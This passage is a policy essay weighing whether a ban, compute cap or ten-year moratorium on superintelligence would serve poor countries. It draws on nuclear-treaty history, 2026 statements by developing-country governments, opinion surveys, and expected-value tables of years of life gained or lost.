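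The nuclear powers' record on disarmament is worse. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and 12,241 in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow around the end of the Cold War, when reductions suited both. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and some nuclear powers are now adding weapons.

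Poor countries have received something from the third part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, which is help with peaceful nuclear technology. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease that kills cattle, by releasing males sterilized by radiation. But more than half a century after the treaty took effect, South Africa has Africa's only working nuclear power station.

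Countries without nuclear weapons have found it hard to enforce the nuclear powers' side of the bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so they could threaten not to renew it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to work for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which still doesn't exist. Members review the treaty about every five years but last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest draft dropped a call for the United States and Russia to start negotiating new limits, but members couldn't agree even on that weaker text.

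The NPT stays in force when a review conference fails, and disagreement over disarmament wasn't the only cause of this failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and thinks such conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, reports that six months later members were still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

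Unlike the nuclear treaty, a ban on superintelligence would apply to something nobody has yet, and nobody would be allowed to keep it. The ban would be closer to the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which prohibits them for every member. But that convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. A ban on superintelligence would probably need inspections, and it matters a good deal who would carry them out.

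### Who would inspect whom

Miotti thinks satellites could help governments monitor large data centres. In Persuasion he also says Western countries and like-minded democracies control the supply chain for advanced chips. He proposes that members of an agreement use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who try to build superintelligence. The United States and China could each easily enforce a ban against most poor countries, which could do little to enforce it against either of them.

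Nuclear inspections have been unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons must open their nuclear sites to inspectors, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. Inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999 American officials admitted that their spies had worked on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. An AI inspector might see which ministries use a data centre and what they use it for.

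Enforcement can also go beyond inspection to military force. In June 2025 the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, and Iran has not let inspectors into them since, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). By contrast, India got an exemption from nuclear trade restrictions in 2008 without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Under a superintelligence ban, powerful countries may again treat violators differently depending on how useful they are.

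Inspectors who enforced a ban even-handedly would spend most of their time in the United States and China, which have about 82 per cent of AI computing power. A poor country with no large data centres would have little to inspect. It might gain some bargaining power, because a worldwide ban needs its signature and companies might otherwise move there to escape the rules.

The deal in the earlier table allows a rough estimate of when a ban would improve a poor state's bargaining position. With two rivals bidding, the state got 60. Suppose a ban preserves that result but inspections reduce it to 55. Without a ban, suppose the state gets 25 if one country gains a decisive lead and 100 if several suppliers compete and the world becomes much richer. The state can then expect a better deal under the ban if the chance of a decisive lead is above 60 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance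 that somebody breaks the ban and gains the same lead, the ban's expected value falls to 46 and the threshold rises to 72 per cent. These figures leave out the risk of catastrophe and measure only the government's gains, which may not reach its poorest citizens.

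## Check what poorer countries and their citizens ask for

So far we have estimated what a ban would do for poor people without asking what they want. Their views matter partly as evidence, because a farmer in Niger knows better than an economist in London how badly she wants a higher income and how much danger she would accept to get it. Imposing either the risk of superintelligence or a ban on people who haven't agreed to it may also be unfair, even if they end up better off.

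A person's opinion is good evidence only on subjects they know about. The farmer can't tell whether ten more years of research would make superintelligence safer, and her president probably can't either. But if her agreement matters in itself, an ill-informed refusal may still count, just as doctors must respect a patient who refuses an operation for a bad reason.

### Whether the risk or the ban needs consent

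The majority vote that Häggström wants could leave the poor outvoted. Giving everyone a veto would rule out even driving, since driving endangers bystanders. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule: we may expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A speeding ambulance might hit a pedestrian, but she may need an ambulance herself one day.

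Under Hansson's rule, developers would wrong a villager by exposing her to a risk of extinction for benefits that would probably never reach her. The risk might be acceptable if she could expect a fair share of the benefits, even though nobody had asked her.

Opponents of a ban can similarly complain that a treaty among powerful countries would deny cures to patients who never voted for it. Supporters might answer that nobody needs permission to refrain from something dangerous. But a ban also stops others who are willing to go ahead, so it needs a justification too.

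If banning superintelligence and building it both need poor people's consent, and they have agreed to neither, consent alone can't decide between them. The best argument for waiting is that governments can repeal a ban if poor people turn out to oppose it, but extinction would be permanent. A repeal would still come too late for anyone who had died in the meantime. The argument therefore supports a ban that governments review regularly after consulting poor people, and gives little support to a permanent one. The Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition for lifting the ban, but this would serve the purpose only if it included the public in poor countries.

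### What governments asked for in 2026

In September 2026, 128 delegations addressed AI during the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). Other officials' counts differed slightly, but all show a large increase.

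Rahman, who was summing up the debate rather than setting out Bangladesh's policy, said many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of DR Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely use technologies designed elsewhere or receive standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, thought well-governed AI could improve public services and widen access to knowledge, but warned that poorly governed AI could displace workers, expose critical systems and leave developing countries dependent on others. None of the three called for a ban in these remarks.

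Kenya and South Africa went further on safety. Their presidents were among the first to sign the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway organised. It asks for mandatory testing before companies deploy advanced models, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Such an institution might enforce a ban, but the signatories didn't say what should happen once AI crossed a threshold. The organisers deliberately didn't ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek news report.

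Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa had made similar requests earlier that month at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He wanted safeguards that grow stronger as AI becomes more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity, according to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*. President Lula of Brazil criticised a handful of technology companies for racing without ethical limits and told the UN it would be unforgivable not to regulate them, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

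India has put more emphasis on access. At its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, 86 countries endorsed a declaration on making AI more affordable and widely available (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). The declaration supported open-source applications, and its main safety measures were voluntary. Duncan Cass-Beggs, an expert on AI risk at a Canadian think tank, told the summit that the whole world might have an interest in delaying superintelligence until people could control it. Jitin Prasada, an Indian minister, instead praised his country's policy of avoiding over-regulation (Republic World, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

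The African Union has also leaned towards adopting AI. In April, Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, chaired a meeting of the Union's Peace and Security Council and called adoption a strategic necessity. He also wanted urgent rules against disinformation, cybercrime and misuse by terrorists, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026). The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, addressed technology more generally at its 2023 summit in Havana, where it rejected monopolies that hold back poorer countries.

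In November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Barbados is no longer a poor country, but it is small and buys its AI from abroad. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the power to cut off a supplier's models in an emergency as a condition of buying them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados could use that power to stop a faulty model from running one of its hospitals, but not to shut down a superintelligence in another country.

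The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, came closest to asking for a slower pace. In September he called for "responsible pacing" of AI development, and in Bridgetown he said models must not advance faster than people's ability to keep them safe. He also proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's final declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

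These requests are easy to confuse, and a ban on superintelligence would meet some of them much better than others.

| Request | Who made it | Whether a ban would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable access to AI | Signatories of the India summit declaration | No, but the two are compatible if ordinary AI stays legal and cheap |
| A voice in the rules | DR Congo | Only if poorer states help to write and run the ban |
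| Testing and incident reports | Kenya, South Africa | Partly, because permitted AI would still need both |
| Power to cut off a system | Barbados | No, because a buyer would still need a way to stop permitted AI |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | No low-income government, as far as is known | Yes |

### How to read the silence on a ban

No low-income country appears to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence. The call by Finland and Norway requests testing and standards, so signing it isn't the same as endorsing a ban. No low-income country was among its first signatories, and 32 states had signed it by November, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

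These governments may be silent because nobody has asked them to vote on a treaty and many have few people who could advise them on one. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never taken part in any discussion of the subject before. Low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer security incidents, while high-income countries have 500. Some governments may also fear offending the United States, since President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any global scheme to control AI.

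But poor countries have asked for prohibitions on AI before. In April 2024 the West African bloc ECOWAS, which includes low-income countries such as Sierra Leone and Liberia, called for a binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. If these governments had considered a superintelligence ban equally urgent, at least a few would probably have said so. Their silence suggests that a ban is not yet a priority for them, though it doesn't show that they would vote against one.

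### What surveys can tell us

Several large surveys have asked people in poorer countries about AI. Gallup's World Risk Poll, conducted for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, is especially useful because it covers a number of low-income countries. The polling company Ipsos, the UNDP and the Pew Research Center have asked about AI more recently.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
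|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | About 125,000 people in 121 countries | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in your country over the next 20 years? | 39% help, 28% harm |
| Ipsos, 2024 | About 23,700 people in 32 countries, mostly online | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | 80% agreed in Indonesia, 39% in the United States |
| UNDP, 2024–25 | People in 21 countries | Will AI make you more productive? | 70% expected this in countries with low or medium human development |
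| Pew, 2025 | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria | Are you more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life? | In the median country, 16% were more excited, 34% more concerned and 42% equally both |

These questions are about AI in general, not about prohibiting superintelligence. Pollsters have asked about a prohibition mostly in rich countries. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent of whom thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its wording may have influenced the answers. We would learn little about opinion in Malawi from even a perfect American poll, because people there have different reasons for accepting or refusing the risk.

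Online surveys also miss most of the global poor. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2024. We can calculate how much this matters:

Lowest possible support = share of people the survey can reach × support among them

Highest possible support = lowest possible support + share it can't reach

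Suppose 80 per cent of internet users in a low-income country say that AI does more good than harm. Support in the whole population could then be anywhere from 22 per cent, if everyone offline disagrees, to 95 per cent, if everyone offline agrees. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but we can't work out where from the survey. Interviewing more internet users wouldn't help, because the survey would still leave out everyone offline.

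Interviewers can reach poorer people by visiting their homes, as Pew did in Kenya and India. But only 12 per cent of Kenyans and 14 per cent of Indians in its survey had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Many respondents were therefore giving opinions on something they knew little about, and they probably know even less about superintelligence.

In a better survey, interviewers would visit a random sample of homes in low-income countries, explain what superintelligence is, and say which kinds of AI would stay legal under the ban. They would describe both the hoped-for cures and the risk of extinction, in random order in case people favour whatever they hear last. They could also ask whether people would accept a one-in-ten risk of everyone dying for a one-in-five chance of 20 more years of life. The answers would test the thresholds calculated earlier, which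 are based only on assumptions about how poor people would weigh such a gamble.

Until such a survey exists, it is a mistake to cite optimism about AI as evidence of opposition to a ban. A mother in Ghana may be delighted with her daughter's AI mathematics tutor and still want governments to prohibit superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, holds both views. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he supports controllable AI tools that could cure diseases but wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

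The opposite mistake is to count every demand for control as support for a ban. Aguirre's headline could give the impression that Finland and Norway support one, but their call doesn't mention superintelligence. His statement is more careful, since he welcomes what governments have requested and then asks for much more. Ohemeng-Boamah likewise writes in the Mail & Guardian that the AI company insiders who want regulation are not trying to halt AI.

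### Whether governments speak for their poorest citizens

Even if a government endorses a ban, its poorest citizens might not agree. Noam Lupu and Zach Warner (2022) compared surveys of politicians and citizens in 52 countries over 33 years and found that politicians' views on economic questions were generally closer to those of richer citizens. Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed the September call, but two years earlier he had to withdraw a tax bill after young protesters stormed parliament. His signature is therefore weak evidence of what a Kenyan labourer thinks about AI.

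Some of the requests would benefit officials and businesses first. If a government gets the national computing power it asks for, universities, banks and the security services will probably use it before a village clinic does. A seat in negotiations may help the country as a whole or mainly its diplomats.

However, a foreign campaigner who claims to speak for the poor, whether for or against a ban, usually has an even weaker mandate than their government does. Governments know about some dangers that their citizens can't easily see, such as attacks on the central bank, and they largely want the same thing as their poor citizens when it comes to avoiding a catastrophe. Their views therefore deserve more weight on that than on a new data centre.

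## Compare three kinds of ban and the terms that would change the result

Three cases cover most of what campaigners and legislators want. A narrow ban prohibits only superintelligence and lasts until researchers can make it safe. A computing cap limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, restricts research that would make AI more capable, and has no end date. A ten-year moratorium stops work on superintelligence and gives poorer states payments, access to permitted AI, and votes in return. Nobody has proposed exactly this moratorium, though its parts appear in several plans.

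*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the closest to a full text for the computing cap. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model of 2024. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² operations, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips can complete in about a week. The draft also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. A cap alone would therefore soon stop very little.

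### The inputs

The 20-year-old from the earlier calculations has 50 years left, and the benefits of superintelligence take 20 years to reach her. If it arrives in year 5, she can enjoy them for 25 years, compared with only five if it arrives in year 25. The first calculation ignored this loss of time, so long bans did better in it. The arrival dates and shares of risk in this table are guesses.

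| Course | Superintelligence arrives | Share of the race's risk that remains | Years she could have the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Year 5 | 100% | 25 |
| Pacing | Year 10 | 40% | 20 |
| Narrow ban | Year 25 | 40% | 5 |
| Computing cap | Never, unless someone breaks the cap | 20% | 0 |
| Ten-year moratorium | Year 15 | 30% | 15 |

The shares allow for cheating. The narrow ban leaves a good deal of risk because companies could keep working right up to the line, and one of them might cross it. The cap's share is 20 per cent, the chance that someone breaks it in year 15 and takes on the full risk of the race. The moratorium delays arrival until year 15 because companies would still have five years of work to do when it ended.

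The low, middle and high values for the risk in a race are 1, 10 and 25 per cent. These are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of estimates by the AI researchers surveyed in 2024, who estimated the risk from AI in general rather than from a race.

Everything else converts into years of ordinary life for her. Take the moratorium against a race:

- She loses ten years of benefits. With a reach of 60 per cent and a gain of 0.9, that costs her 10 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 5.4 years.
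- If superintelligence would avert a quarter of deaths, the delay costs the average African 10 × ¼ × 0.75% × 40, or about 0.8 years. This is the same loss as the 30 million deaths counted earlier.
- When superintelligence arrives in a race, she has the equivalent of 60.4 years to lose, including the benefits, so a 10 per cent risk costs her 6.0. Under the moratorium she has a 3 per cent chance of losing 44.2, which costs 1.3. The moratorium therefore saves her 4.7 years.

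In the earlier calculation, industrialisation was worth about ten years to her. The middle guess is that the long bans raise her country's chance of industrialising by 5 percentage points and the moratorium raises it by 3. The payments are $100 a year for ten years to each of the 808 million people below the poverty line, which would cost $81 billion a year. They would be worth 0.9 years to her if they were made, and the middle guess is that there is an even chance of that. Under the computing cap, she also loses, at a guess, one year of improvements in ordinary AI.

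### The three bans against a race

Brackets give the low and high values.

| Years of ordinary life | Narrow ban | Computing cap | Ten-year moratorium | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone gain | −10.8 (−16.2 to −5.4) | −14.5 (−21.3 to −7.8) | −5.4 (−8.1 to −2.7) | Guess: reach of 90, 60 or 30% |
| Deaths during the delay | −1.5 (−3.0 to −0.6) | −1.9 (−3.8 to −0.8) | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.3) | Measured death rate; share averted (half, a quarter, a tenth) is a guess |
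| Catastrophe risk avoided | +4.9 (+0.5 to +12.3) | +5.2 (+0.5 to +12.9) | +4.7 (+0.5 to +11.8) | Survey for the race's risk; share removed is a guess |
| Exports | +0.5 (0 to +2.0) | +0.5 (0 to +2.0) | +0.3 (0 to +1.0) | Guess |
| Income from payments | 0 | 0 | +0.4 (0 to +0.9) | Guess |
| Bargaining power | 0 (−1.0 to +1.0) | −0.5 (−1.5 to +0.5) | +0.5 (−0.5 to +1.5) | Guess, with no data behind it |
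| Total at middle values | −6.9 | −11.2 | −0.3 | |

At the middle values, the moratorium and the race are too close to tell which is better for her. The two longer bans are much worse, mainly because they keep the benefits from her for 20 years or more. Exports and bargaining power can't make up for that loss under either ban. Even if both took their highest values, she would still lose more than four years under the narrow ban.

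The gain of 0.9 is an invented figure. The table also leaves out two large considerations: the possibility of people living for several centuries, which would favour the race, and concern for later generations, which would favour a ban.

### The three bans against pacing

| Years of ordinary life, middle values | Narrow ban | Computing cap | Ten-year moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone gain | −8.1 | −11.8 | −2.7 |
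| Deaths during the delay | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Catastrophe risk avoided | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Exports | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Income from payments | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Bargaining power | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −7.8 | −12.2 | −1.2 |

Every ban looks worse here, because pacing has already removed most of the risk. If pacing leaves the risk at the full 10 per cent, the moratorium is 1.9 years ahead. But if five extra years of research under pacing achieve nothing, it is hard to see why ten years under a moratorium would achieve much. If neither reduces the risk, pacing is again ahead by 1.2 years. A supporter of the moratorium has to explain why researchers would do better under it, for example because companies would no longer be racing each other.

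### What flips the verdict

The result depends most on the risk in a race and the reach of the benefits. The next table shows the lowest risk in a race at which each ban is better for her, with the other inputs at their middle values.

| Ban | Against a race: reach 30% | Reach 60% | Reach 90% | Against pacing: reach 30% | Reach 60% | Reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | 15% | 24% | 31% | 59% | 91% | Never |
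| Computing cap | 21% | 32% | 40% | 75% | Never | Never |
| Ten-year moratorium | 5% | 10% | 14% | 10% | 26% | 39% |

At a risk of 25 per cent, the moratorium easily beats a race at any of these levels of reach, and the narrow ban just beats a race at a reach of 60 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, all three bans are bad for her. Younger people should accept a ban at a lower risk. For a child of eight with 62 years left, the risk above which the narrow ban beats a race falls from 24 to 19 per cent.

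The third important input is how much safer a delay makes superintelligence. If ten years of research did not reduce the risk, the moratorium would beat a race only if the risk were above 30 per cent, rather than above 10 per cent. Bostrom warns that a pause could even add to the danger. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, companies could make a sudden leap when it ends, and society would have had no practice with the intermediate systems.

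A guaranteed $300 a year could also change the result. It would be worth about 2.2 years to her, enough to put the moratorium ahead of pacing at the middle values. The payments would cost $242 billion a year, somewhat more than all official aid in 2024. But governments could make the same payments under pacing, so only payments made because of the ban count in its favour.

### Terms that would help the poor

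A worldwide ban needs poorer states to sign, so they can ask for something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that sharing AI resources could persuade countries that don't lead in AI to join. The institute's draft also mentions rewards, such as access to AI infrastructure, but it allows economic sanctions against states that need more persuading. A poor state would do best to settle the terms before signing.

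**Scope.** A well-drawn limit keeps AI tutors, clinical tools and crop models legal. Under the institute's draft, someone in Kano could adapt an existing model to Hausa without approval if the work took less than 10²² operations, or with approval up to 10²³. The treaty's technical body could exempt medical technology from the cap, though the United States or China could veto the exemption. Efficiency research is a harder case because methods that get more ability out of less computing power would put a better tutor on a cheap phone but would also help people get around the cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research but does not settle which research counts as forbidden. Generous exemptions increase the risk to everyone, while the draft has the United States and China pay for the inspectorate. The ban's scope is too wide if makers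 of health and language tools wait many months for approval or give up, and too narrow if permitted models start to show the abilities the ban was meant to prevent.

**The condition for ending the ban.** A clear condition gives poor people some prospect of the cures. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. He explains why such criteria are hard to write. A date is easy to verify but doesn't measure safety. Progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to verify. If ending the ban depended on a low number of AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep the ban could cause one.

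Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, so the poorest countries might have no say in that decision.

Campaigners often want more than safety. Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US list seven further conditions that might apply once researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. These include plans for job losses, limits on control by companies or single countries, and broad consent, perhaps through a global referendum. Several would protect the poor, but each makes the ban less likely ever to end. If safety and the seven other conditions each had an independent four-in-five chance of being met within 25 years, the chance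 of meeting all eight would be only 17 per cent.

If governments lift the ban before the research is ready, everyone faces more risk. Governments could also keep the ban too long. The warning signs are a deadline that passes without written criteria, and new conditions that appear whenever researchers meet the old ones.

**Access to permitted AI.** Several plans offer access as a reward for joining. Under *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), one international body would do the most advanced research during a global moratorium and share the benefits among member states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a body that would acquire or develop AI for people the market underserves and deliver it with local businesses and governments. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), members get technical help and non-members lose access to the best chips. But when access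 is a reward for joining, a villager can lose her clinic's AI because her president refused to sign.

Access to AI could be cheap. The Ghanaian mathematics tutor cost about five dollars a pupil, and spending that much on each person below the poverty line would come to $4 billion a year. AI companies could cover this through discounts, or rich governments could pay the companies. Rising use among people in low-income countries would be better evidence of success than a new data centre in the capital.

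**Money for known health remedies.** This is the most direct way to make up for the deaths during a delay. If it costs $5,000 to save a life, saving 3 million Africans a year, as many as might die because of the delay, would take $15 billion a year. The real figure would be higher, because the cheapest lives to save come first and some districts have too few nurses to spend the money well. But bed nets and vaccines would start saving lives in the first year, while the delayed cures would have taken decades to arrive. Rich governments would have to pay, perhaps from a tax on AI companies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests funds run by the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, although for AI development rather than bed nets. Donors can easily relabel old aid as new, so the sign of failure would be no rise in total health aid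 or vaccination rates.

**Research on diseases of the poor.** In the earlier malaria example, the ban delayed a vaccine by 13 years because researchers using permitted AI didn't find one until year 20. If extra money helped them find one in year 12, the delay would shrink to five years, and the expected loss would fall from 7.8 years of protection to 3. Donors can tie their money to results. In 2009, for example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if companies supplied them at a low price. A research fund is failing if it produces papers and announcements but no candidate drug or vaccine enters human trials within a few years.

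**A vote on lifting the ban.** In the institute's draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the decision-making council. Other countries could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Since both members must agree to any change, either could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

The fund that helps developing countries stop using ozone-destroying chemicals offers a better model. Its committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones, and if it can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of each group. A similar rule would prevent rich states from ending a superintelligence ban while poor states still bore the risk without a share of the benefits. It would also stop poorer states from ending the ban on their own, and they might sometimes block a relaxation that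 their own patients needed. The great powers would have to give up some control, so this may be the hardest term to get. The rule will have failed if Washington and Beijing make the real decisions in private and the vote merely confirms them.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Four of them matter especially to the poor.

A partial ban may push development underground or to less cooperative states. The poor would then wait longer for the benefits and still face the danger, perhaps from less careful developers. A poor country that hosted a company fleeing the ban might also become a target for sanctions or air strikes. Supporters of a ban largely agree that a partial one would fail. The institute's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and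 that a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose tracking AI chips everywhere and denying them to countries that don't join. That is plausible while training needs thousands of specialised chips, but the researchers concede that new methods could make it unworkable.

A ban may also exempt the armed forces. Bostrom expects such an exemption to push AI work from civilian companies into military programmes, which would be less open, more interested in destructive uses and possibly worse at safety research. The poor would still face the risk but would not get the medicines. The institute's draft has no military exemption, allows inspections on demand and protects whistleblowers, though the institute admits that spies may struggle to detect work inside military bases. A national ban, such as the one ControlAI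 has drafted for the United States, is more exposed to this problem because it leaves other AI development for defence legal.

Recession is the third danger. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and the institute's researchers accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A crash would reduce poor countries' exports, the aid they receive and the money relatives send from abroad. The World Bank estimated that the 2008 financial crisis left 64 million more people in extreme poverty by 2010. Still, a recession would probably not decide the comparison. If the 20-year-old lost 5 per cent of her income for three years, she would lose the equivalent of about 0.06 years of ordinary life on the scale used here, though a family already short of food could lose a child. Supporters of a ban reply that people would keep the AI they already have. When he presented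 the American bill, Casar said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). That would protect some of the industry's income, but not share prices that depend on far more powerful systems.

The fourth danger, that a temporary ban becomes permanent, involves much larger losses. The moratorium gives the 20-year-old 15 years of benefits. If it never ended, she would lose nearly eight years of ordinary life, after allowing for the risk she would escape. A one-in-four chance of this is therefore an expected loss of about two years, which would make the moratorium clearly worse for her than a race, instead of nearly equal to it.

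Some temporary bans have ended quickly, and others have become permanent. Biologists who halted some genetic engineering in 1974 resumed it under safety rules within two years. Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months in 2011, then decided to close all of them, and shut the last in 2023. Bostrom suggests that a delay could keep growing if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, because they will always have reason to wait a little longer. These people will rarely be poor either. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest danger of becoming permanent, because no country would be left to show the others what they were missing. The enforcement that keeps development from moving elsewhere would therefore also make the ban harder to end.

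Supporters of a ban give different answers. Elmore and De Simone don't consider an indefinite pause a failure, since they want people to weigh it against ever building superintelligence. The institute's researchers say leaders could end a long halt early if they came to think a shorter one was enough. But their draft keeps the ban in place unless both council members agree to lift it, and no poor country can force a decision. Finke's expiry date puts the burden on those who want to extend the ban, though it also gives companies a date to prepare for. An expiry date is probably the better default for a poor person who may not live to see a second extension, provided the research has made superintelligence safer by the time the ban expires.
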